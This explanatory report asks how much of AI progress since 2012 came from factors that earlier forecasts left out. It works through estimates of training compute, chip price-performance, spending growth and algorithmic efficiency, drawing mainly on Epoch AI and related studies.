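# How much of AI progress since 2012 came from factors missing from earlier forecasts

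## What counts as a driver and what counts as foreseen

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since 2012. That year, a program called AlexNet beat older methods by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs, and much of the field soon adopted its approach. AlexNet could only label pictures. By 2025, the leading systems wrote working software from simple instructions and solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

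Throughout the period since 2012, people published forecasts of AI progress. Some extended trends in computer hardware, some polled researchers, and a few built quantitative models. The share of progress that came from factors they left out matters to anyone making a forecast now. If earlier forecasters listed nearly every important factor and only misjudged how fast each would change, a careful forecaster today can list the same factors and widen the ranges. If much of the progress came from factors nobody listed, today's forecasts are probably missing a similar share, and the past record is the best guide to how large it is.

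This report needs a list of the drivers of AI progress and a list of the factors each forecaster had taken into account. A driver is any input or invention that made AI systems more capable, such as cheaper chips, higher spending, a new network design or better data.

### How a model gets its abilities

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. An input such as a picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns that list into a new one by multiplying and adding, and the last layer gives the answer. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the answer with the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for millions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is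 the next token (a word or a piece of one), so ordinary text supplies both.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

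Data covers both the number and the quality of the examples. Architecture is the layout of the network, meaning which numbers feed into which and in what order. Most current systems use the transformer architecture. Its central part, the attention mechanism, lets the network weigh each piece of the input against every other piece.

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the computing. In this stage, the network learns broad knowledge from an enormous body of general text or images. Post-training then shapes behaviour and skills. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. Reasoning training rewards correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the model learns to work through a problem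 at length before answering. That work takes inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

The main drivers since 2012, in rough order of arrival, are these:

- 2012, GPU training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many multiplications at once.
- 2017, the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation.
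- From about 2018, larger budgets. Companies began to spend far more on single training runs. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).
- 2019, web-scale text. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. An open version of that collection holds about 9 billion tokens; by 2025, as Patel and Han (2026) describe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used trained classifiers to pick out the useful text.
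- 2022, RLHF. OpenAI applied it to large language models in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT. The basic technique dates from 2017.
- 2024, reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model of this type.

### A common unit

Comparing the effect of a larger budget with that of an idea such as the transformer requires a common unit, usually training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model with the improvement and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to perform equally well.

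Suppose a model scores 60% on a test after 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, and a better training method raises the score to 70% with the same compute. The old method would have needed 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach 70%, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5. If the developer keeps the new method and uses 100 times as much compute for the next run, effective compute grows 500-fold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from all improvements since a reference date. Growth of 500-fold is 2.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), of which compute contributed 2.0 (74%) and the method 0.7 (26%). Shares of growth make sense only in orders of magnitude, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add.

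Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is somewhat misleading. Ho and colleagues cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data in their figures, and an essay from the research group Epoch AI suggests that data may account for most of this progress.

The unit has other weaknesses that matter when judging what a forecaster missed. The size of a gain depends on the task. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth a factor of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. The gain also depends on the starting point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) considers a series of ever larger transformers with one later refinement. The series improves by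 about 63% a year when compared with a recurrent network, the older design that reads text one token at a time, but it has a constant twofold advantage over a plain transformer and so shows no annual growth. The results differ because the recurrent network makes poorer use of extra compute, so the gap widens as the models grow.

Some inventions fit the unit badly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of techniques that made long inputs practical by cutting the memory those inputs need. One of these techniques made the model slightly worse at any fixed input length, so a test on short texts would show a decline even though the technique opened up new uses.

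### Named, aggregated or absent

A driver can be named, aggregated or absent in a forecast. It is named if the forecaster listed it, as when someone in 2012 wrote that faster chips would bring better AI. It is aggregated if only a general trend term covers it, as when the forecaster expected algorithms to improve by a certain amount each year without saying how. It is absent if it is neither listed nor covered by a trend term. For example, RLHF is absent from a projection based only on hardware speed.

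The broad drivers, computing power, data and algorithms, were all in print before 2012. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, traces the idea that AI would leap ahead once raw computing power passed certain thresholds to Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil. For data, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work from 2001 in which performance rose reliably as the training set grew. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the US President's council of science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" even those from faster processors. Hardly any driver was missing, then, if naming it in broad terms is enough. But naming a driver commits a forecaster to very little, because without a number it gives no reason to expect one level of ability over another in 2026.

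A forecaster can also list the right driver but misjudge its size. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 expects spending on training to double every year for five years, a factor of 32. Spending instead quadruples every year, a factor of 1,024, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 32, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Another forecaster gets spending exactly right but has no term for a new training method worth a factor of 32. Both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, so a score based only on outcomes cannot distinguish a misjudged driver from a missing one.

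To separate them, put the true growth of spending into each forecaster's own calculation and run it again. The gap closes for the forecaster who named spending at the wrong rate. It stays open for the one whose list lacked the method. The cure differs as well. A wrong rate calls for a wider range around a number already in the forecast, and the true rate may lie on either side of it. An absent driver can only leave the forecast too slow, so the correction has a direction. (An obstacle that nobody listed would do the reverse.)

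Aggregated terms such as "algorithmic progress" make this test easy to cheat on. Once the outcome is known, one can always raise the term's rate until the forecast matches, and then no factor counts as missing. A forecast should get credit for a trend term only up to the range that the forecaster wrote down beforehand.

### Does "steady algorithmic progress" cover the transformer?

Take a forecaster in 2012 who assumes steady algorithmic progress. Five years later the transformer appears. Did this person foresee it?

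Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at fields from chess programs to the factoring of large numbers and found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps, which made progress fairly smooth. If hardware doubles every two years, it improves by about 1.5 orders of magnitude in a decade. Applying Grace's ratio to orders of magnitude gives a further 0.75 to 1.5 from algorithms.

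Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave about a sevenfold gain, or 0.86 orders of magnitude. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the pace they measured for language models, which would make the transformer an ordinary part of a steady trend, easily covered by the forecaster's term for algorithmic progress. At Grace's pace, though, the same gain takes between six and eleven years, so the 2012 term would have covered the transformer and little else that decade. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gain grows with scale, reaching several hundredfold by extrapolation at 2023 budgets, the 2012 term would have been too small to cover even the transformer.

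Algorithm terms also miss part of the transformer's contribution, which was to make much bigger training runs practical. A recurrent network must finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. Vaswani and colleagues removed that constraint with the transformer, and their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. This part of the contribution appears under compute in the accounts, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low for this reason.

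The same dispute arose over a later forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much compute it might need. *Biological Anchors* (Scott Alexander, 2022) recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because a change of paradigm could make its compute figures irrelevant. Yudkowsky wrote his objection as a dialogue, in which Open Philanthropy replies that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress, with the compute required halving every two to three years. In Alexander's paraphrase of this reply, critics were free to set the term to "some kind of crazy high value". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that improvements since 2020 could indeed be measured as multiples of compute.

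This supports using aggregated terms, because if a new method had done things the old one couldn't do with any amount of compute, no finite multiple would have described the improvement. But the evidence covers only the years after 2020, when the leading language models still used the transformer. It also bears only on the choice of unit and doesn't establish the rate of progress.

The 2012 forecaster therefore gets partial credit for the transformer. The transformer's gains count as aggregated up to the 0.75 to 1.5 orders of magnitude that the forecast's trend term allowed for all algorithmic improvements together. Any gain beyond that counts as a trend term at the wrong rate. The transformer also affected how much compute developers could use, and its effect there counts as absent unless the forecaster had separately allowed for larger training runs.

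### Why shares are not unique

That last effect is an interaction, meaning that the value of one driver depends on the presence of another. When drivers interact, we can't assign each one a single correct share. Suppose a system scores as follows.

| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10 |
| New method | 2 | 100 |

The score rises from 1 at the top left to 100 at the bottom right, or two orders of magnitude. If compute is added first, it raises the score from 1 to 10, and the method then raises it from 10 to 100, so each contributes 1.0 order of magnitude. If the method is added first, it raises the score only from 1 to 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, which leaves 1.7 for compute. Both accounts are arithmetically correct. If the drivers' separate effects simply multiplied, the new method with large compute would score 20. The remaining factor of five, or 0.7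 orders of magnitude, appears only when both drivers are present, and it is credited to whichever is added last.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the gain each driver adds over all possible orders of adding the drivers. Here the method gets (1.0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 and compute gets (1.0 + 1.7)/2 = 1.35, so the two split the joint 0.7 evenly. The shares always add up to the total, and drivers that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applies the rule to algorithms, compute and data, which have six possible orders, and attributes 25% to 70% of the gains in image recognition to algorithms. Ho and colleagues use the same rule and attribute 5% to 40% of the gains in language models to algorithms.

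The averaging and the scale are both conventions. The method's share in the example is about a third when measured in orders of magnitude, but 46% when the same averaging is applied to raw points, where the total rise is 99.

Real drivers interact to varying degrees. The Epoch AI essay argues that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 and became important only at much larger scales, which is the pattern in the table. Smaller refinements can overlap, so that their combined gain is less than the product of their separate gains. In a set tested by Gundlach and colleagues, that product was about 22, but the combined gain was about 8. Patel and Han tested every pairing of seven model recipes with seven text collections and found little interaction, with the separate effects of recipe and data explaining 88% of the variation in test scores.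 However, their models were small, and interactions with scale matter most for the leading systems.

The Shapley value is often the wrong number for judging a forecast. Someone who expected large compute but only the old method would have predicted a score of 10. The outcome was 100, so they would have missed by 1.0 order of magnitude, although the method's Shapley share is 0.65. Someone who expected the new method but only small compute would have predicted 2 and missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude. The two misses add up to 2.7, more than the entire rise, so the misses of different forecasters can't be treated as shares of it.

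### The forecast vintage

Whether a driver counts as missing from a forecast depends on when the forecaster wrote it. In 2012 nobody could have named the transformer. By 2016 a well-informed forecaster could have named its main ingredient, attention, which was already common in translation systems, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. By 2018 the transformer was part of the starting point, so a forecast that didn't mention it does not count as having missed a driver.

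An idea can be in the research literature for years without anyone giving it weight in a forecast. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that the forecasting literature had paid little attention to improvements made after initial training, even though the examples they collected were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed a growing part of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing when models are used. Evidence that these methods worked on large models had moved them from the margins of forecasting to the centre within about three years. It is therefore fair to judge forecasters only on the published ideas they could have known were important.

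Later forecasts will nearly always miss fewer drivers, but this has little to do with foresight. More of the inventions already exist when the forecasts are made, and the forecasts usually cover a shorter period. A 2024 forecast about 2026 leaves two years for something new to appear, while a 2012 forecast about 2026 leaves fourteen. Any figure for the share of progress that forecasters left out should therefore state both the year the forecast was made and the year it was about. For example, a method that arrived in 2017 and was worth one order of magnitude is a possible miss for a 2012 forecast about 2020, but part of the baseline for a 2018 forecast about 2020.

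## Growth in chips, spending and training compute

Computing power is better documented than any other driver of AI progress. Chip makers publish their revenue and chip specifications, and some AI developers report how large a model is and how long they trained it. Epoch AI collects these records, estimates what companies don't disclose, and supplies most of the figures now in use.

### Training compute

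Until about 2010, the compute used to train milestone AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. Since then, the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, doubling every six months. Over ten years, the old pace multiplies compute by 64 and the new one by about 1.3 million. The date of the change is approximate, because few early systems have good records. It also coincides with the move to neural networks trained on GPUs, so the type of system changed as well as the amount of compute.

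Notable models include some that were fairly cheap to train. Training compute has grown faster at the frontier, where Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth at fivefold a year for language models since 2020. The increase from AlexNet to Grok 4 suggests a similar pace. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in 2012. The largest known training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is a billionfold rise in just under 13 years.

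When a developer publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, analysts can estimate the training compute at six operations per weight per token. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Suppose a company is known to own 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A 100-day run at 40% of peak speed would take 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A 70-day run at 30% would take 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and a 130-day run at 50% would take 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Estimates can therefore easily differ by a factor of three even when the number of chips is certain.

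Such errors matter less for the growth rate. If analysts overestimate every undisclosed run by the same factor, the estimated growth rate stays the same. But the estimate is skewed if the errors change over time, for instance because laboratories disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the training compute of frontier language models is four- to sixfold a year, which compounds to between about 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold over six years.

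### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total computing speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 accounted for most of the spending, and then by close to 100% a year as buyers moved to the newer Blackwell chips.

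Three years is a short period for judging a trend, but the growth rate is the same over nine years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. Each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing speed, an increase of 49% a year.

Whole machines have improved more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by about a third each year. All of these estimates fall between 30% and 50% a year.

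None of them fully captures the switch to shorter numbers. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number is stored in half as many bits. The results are less exact, but often exact enough for training. Developers trained early networks with 32-bit numbers and later moved to 16 bits. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats. New formats have taken three or four years to spread.

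Epoch AI's price-performance measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit width of its operations, so 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second score the same as 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Training compute is the number of operations, regardless of their bit width. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit operations can therefore quadruple the training compute a dollar buys (0.6 orders of magnitude) without changing measured price-performance.

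Chips designed specifically for AI have also made computing cheaper, at least for the companies that own the designs. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the TPU's advantage is that Google pays its manufacturing partners their costs plus a margin, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's much larger margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips.

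### Spending and the length of runs

Cottier and Rahman found in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year. Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so these figures rely on estimates of the chip time each run used, multiplied by a price for that time.

The estimated cost of a training run depends heavily on how long the chips last and how close they run to peak speed. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's, with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would occupy 40,000 chips for a year or 160,000 chips for three months. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, a year of its time costs $7,500, and the run uses about $300 million of chip time. If chips last three years and run at 30% of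 peak speed, the same run costs about $530 million. Neither figure includes servers, electricity, staff or earlier experiments.

Companies' total spending on compute is better documented than the cost of individual training runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These totals also include research and answering users' requests, so they don't show how much a training run costs.

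Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares the compute used to train each frontier model with what the same hardware could have supplied in a year. On the current trend, runs will last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036). Working backwards from 2029 at the same rate implies that a frontier run in 2025 would take about three months, compared with three and a half days for the larger transformer of 2017.

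Epoch AI thinks training runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Longer runs have contributed to the growth in training compute, but they therefore can't keep doing so for much longer.

### The stock of chips in 2026

Analysts usually measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s it would take to do as many 8-bit operations per second as all the chips combined. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the stock at 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. The largest site now has about 1.5 million.

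Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's accounts. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware. It divides the hardware revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its price to get the number of chips. For one quarter in early 2024, this gives about 550,000 H100s and closely related H200s, with a 90% interval of 467,000 to 647,000. Google doesn't publish comparable sales, so the estimate for its TPU v6e is less certain, at 40,000 for the third quarter of 2024 with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000.

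The totals don't quite agree. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. But buyers took more than 5 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's price and spending data, so total sales should have been much higher by the end of March. The discrepancy could come from a revision or from a different treatment of chips awaiting installation. It is no larger than the usual uncertainty, since most of the 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

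Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Capacity at the leading laboratories has grown faster. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI derived these numbers indirectly, by calculating how many chips could run on the electric power OpenAI reported, assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips matches Nvidia's sales.

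A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if the laboratory takes a larger share of that supply. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the top laboratories come to hold most of the world's computing power, their growth will have to slow towards that of the industry as a whole.

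### Cheaper chips, more money and longer runs

Training compute that grows 4.1-fold a year increases by about 6.1 orders of magnitude in ten years. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, it accounts for 1.1 of those, or under a fifth. A 2012 projection of training compute based on chip prices alone would therefore have been too low by about five orders of magnitude after a decade. The rest of the growth came mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

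The same arithmetic can separate money (the value of the chips working on a run at any one moment) from time (how long they work). Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in price-performance and the growth in run length gives the growth in money. The table does this for notable models, with price-performance rising 30% a year, and for frontier language models, at their current yearly rates of fivefold growth in compute and 49% growth in price-performance. Both columns assume that run length grows 1.4-fold a year.

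| Source of growth | Notable models, orders of magnitude in ten years | Frontier language models, orders of magnitude in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.1 (19%) | 1.7 (25%) |
| Longer runs | 1.5 (24%) | 1.5 (21%) |
| More money | 3.5 (58%) | 3.8 (54%) |
| Total | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Higher spending accounts for over half of the growth in both columns, rising 2.3-fold a year in the first and 2.4-fold in the second. These rates are what remains after accounting for the other rows, so they include any errors in those rows, along with gains from shorter number formats and from keeping chips busier. The purchase cost of leading supercomputers, a partly independent check, grew somewhat more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year. Spending would still be the largest of the three factors at that rate, but the table probably overstates its share.

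The run-length row of the table is the least certain for the early years. AlexNet trained for five or six days in 2012, so run length had to grow only about 1.2-fold a year to reach three months by 2025. If that rate is closer to the truth for the whole period, longer training runs contributed about half as much as the table shows, and spending contributed correspondingly more.

Published training costs for frontier models have risen 3.5-fold a year, while training compute has risen fivefold. By these figures, higher spending explains 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computing explains 22%. The spending share includes longer training runs, because a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. If run length is counted as a separate factor, spending explains half of the growth.

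### How much capability the compute bought

These records don't show how much models improved with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The fitted trend in training compute is fivefold growth a year across both periods, so even a forecaster who knew that trend exactly would have had no reason to expect scores to start rising faster.

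Some of the faster progress did use more compute, but for inference, which the training figures exclude. Counting operations can mislead for inference too, because speed also depends on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chip stock grew 2.6-fold.

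The records also cannot show why developers spent the money. Developers raised their budgets partly because earlier models had worked well, and those models had worked well partly because of new methods. Some of the growth recorded as compute therefore depended on inventions such as the transformer, without which developers might not have spent the money.

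## Statistical estimates of compute against better methods

Company accounts show what developers spent on chips, but researchers have to estimate the contribution of better methods as a remainder. They collect past models, estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't trace to more labour or capital and therefore attribute to technology. Any error in the estimated effect of compute also makes the remainder wrong.

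### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The simplest approach is to measure how much compute successive methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained AlexNet and a series of later designs, mostly from open-source code, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet's score, which was to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. The most efficient design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, a result that Ajeya Cotra drew on in her 2020 forecast. Chips following Moore's law would have improved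 11-fold over the same seven years.

The 44-fold gain depends on details of the set-up. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures, and stopping it there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. For the later designs, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that shrinks the weight adjustments during training. That change alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

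The choice of target accuracy matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a model whose first guess is right 60% of the time, a little below AlexNet's level, and 0.67 months for one that is right 88% of the time, close to the best models of 2021. An old design can reach a low target with more compute, so better methods save little. It may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high target, if it can get there at all, so the saving looks enormous too.

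Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Compute itself grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency accounted for the remaining factor of 25, or a fifth of the growth measured in orders of magnitude. They thought this understated the role of research, because new abilities were probably a larger part of progress than reaching old ones with less compute.

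### A scaling law with the date in it

Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to models at every level of performance. They gathered results for about 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the score, publication date, number of weights and number of training tokens that the formula requires. The main analysis used at most three models from any one research paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

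The score is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the token that comes next a probability of one in 20, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. A model that is certain and right scores zero. Researchers average the loss over all the tokens in the test text.

The starting point was a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

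L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers choose A, B, α and β to fit the results. The exponents α and β set how quickly the added losses shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

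This formula has no place for better methods: two models with the same N and D get the same loss, whatever their date. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow over time:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N × e<sup>α′(Y − Y₀)</sup> and D<sub>eff</sub> = D × e<sup>β′(Y − Y₀)</sup>

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If β′ is 0.9, each training token has the same effect as 2.5 tokens did a year earlier. The same number of weights and tokens then gives a lower loss each year, and the fit shows how much lower.

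In the published estimates, the data penalty at a fixed amount of data fell by about 0.036 a year in logarithmic terms, and the exponent β was 0.040. Dividing 0.036 by 0.040 gives a yearly growth rate of 0.90 for effective data, which implies a doubling every 9.2 months. For weights, the corresponding figures were 0.004 and 0.068, so effective size grew by only 0.06 a year and would take nearly 12 years to double. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to 0.96, and effective compute doubles every 8.7 months.

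Ho and colleagues refitted the formula many times on random resamples of their models. Their median estimate was that the compute a language model needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which later authors usually round to threefold.

The combined yearly rate is much more certain than the separate rates for weights and data, neither of which differs from zero at the usual standard of statistical significance. In the refits, one rate tended to rise when the other fell, so their sum varied less than either. The estimates therefore don't establish that better methods mainly helped language models get more out of their data. Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly the opposite for image recognition, where almost all the improvements came from using compute better.

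The total also depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, a recalculation years later with updated data kept the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the 95% interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The original interval corresponds to about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes the narrower range, rounded to two- to sixfold.

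### How much of the gain came from compute

Extending the 8-month trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while training compute grew about a million-fold. In orders of magnitude, methods contributed 4.3 and compute 6.0, so compute supplied 58% of the total. This is a long extrapolation. No two models in the records show even a 10,000-fold saving, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model on a very large budget.

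Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known models and attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to compute, with its share rising over time. Algorithms contributed 41% of the gains between a 2012 recurrent network and an improved one from 2016, 19% between the 2012 network and GPT-3, and 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later. Ho and colleagues think compute's share most likely rose because budgets grew faster than methods improved, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the transformer.

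In these figures, "compute" includes extra training text. More text accounted for 47% of the gain from 2012 to 2016, and bigger networks for 13%.

Erdil and Besiroglu had applied a similar approach to image models two years earlier. Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, each with its own yearly improvement. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Compute accounted for roughly 30% to 55% of the gains, more images for up to 28%, and algorithms for the rest. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the split at about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

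In vision too, algorithms' share of the gains shrank, from 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a mid-decade design, to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L. If extra images count as scaling, as extra text does in the language study, scaling accounted for 29% to 75% of the gains. That is less than in language, though the two ranges overlap.

### Newer and faster estimates

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, and their data end in 2023. Later studies mostly use scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training.

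Any one test becomes too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. At fixed compute, the leading models gained 0.297 points a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

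The main weakness is the divisor, which is based on only 12 models. Llama 3.1 gained 0.12 points from the same increase in compute, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two earlier generations. Using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold improvement a year, while using either of the others gives four- or fivefold. Across all three, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives still higher figures. It uses an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of score levels, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level so far, and fits a line through the successive records. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about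 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

These rates measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a known ability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on a leading model's outputs and already know that the ability is possible.

One critic objected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the claim after MIRI's author tested it. Many people think these two models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next ordinary model looks like a large gain in efficiency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached the same score level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute. With the suspect models removed, however, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold.

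The critic's broader complaint, that the method is unstable, holds up. The yearly rates range from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the score level. The method also leaves out inference compute, which raises the scores of the newest models because they generate long reasoning before answering. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up. MIRI's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

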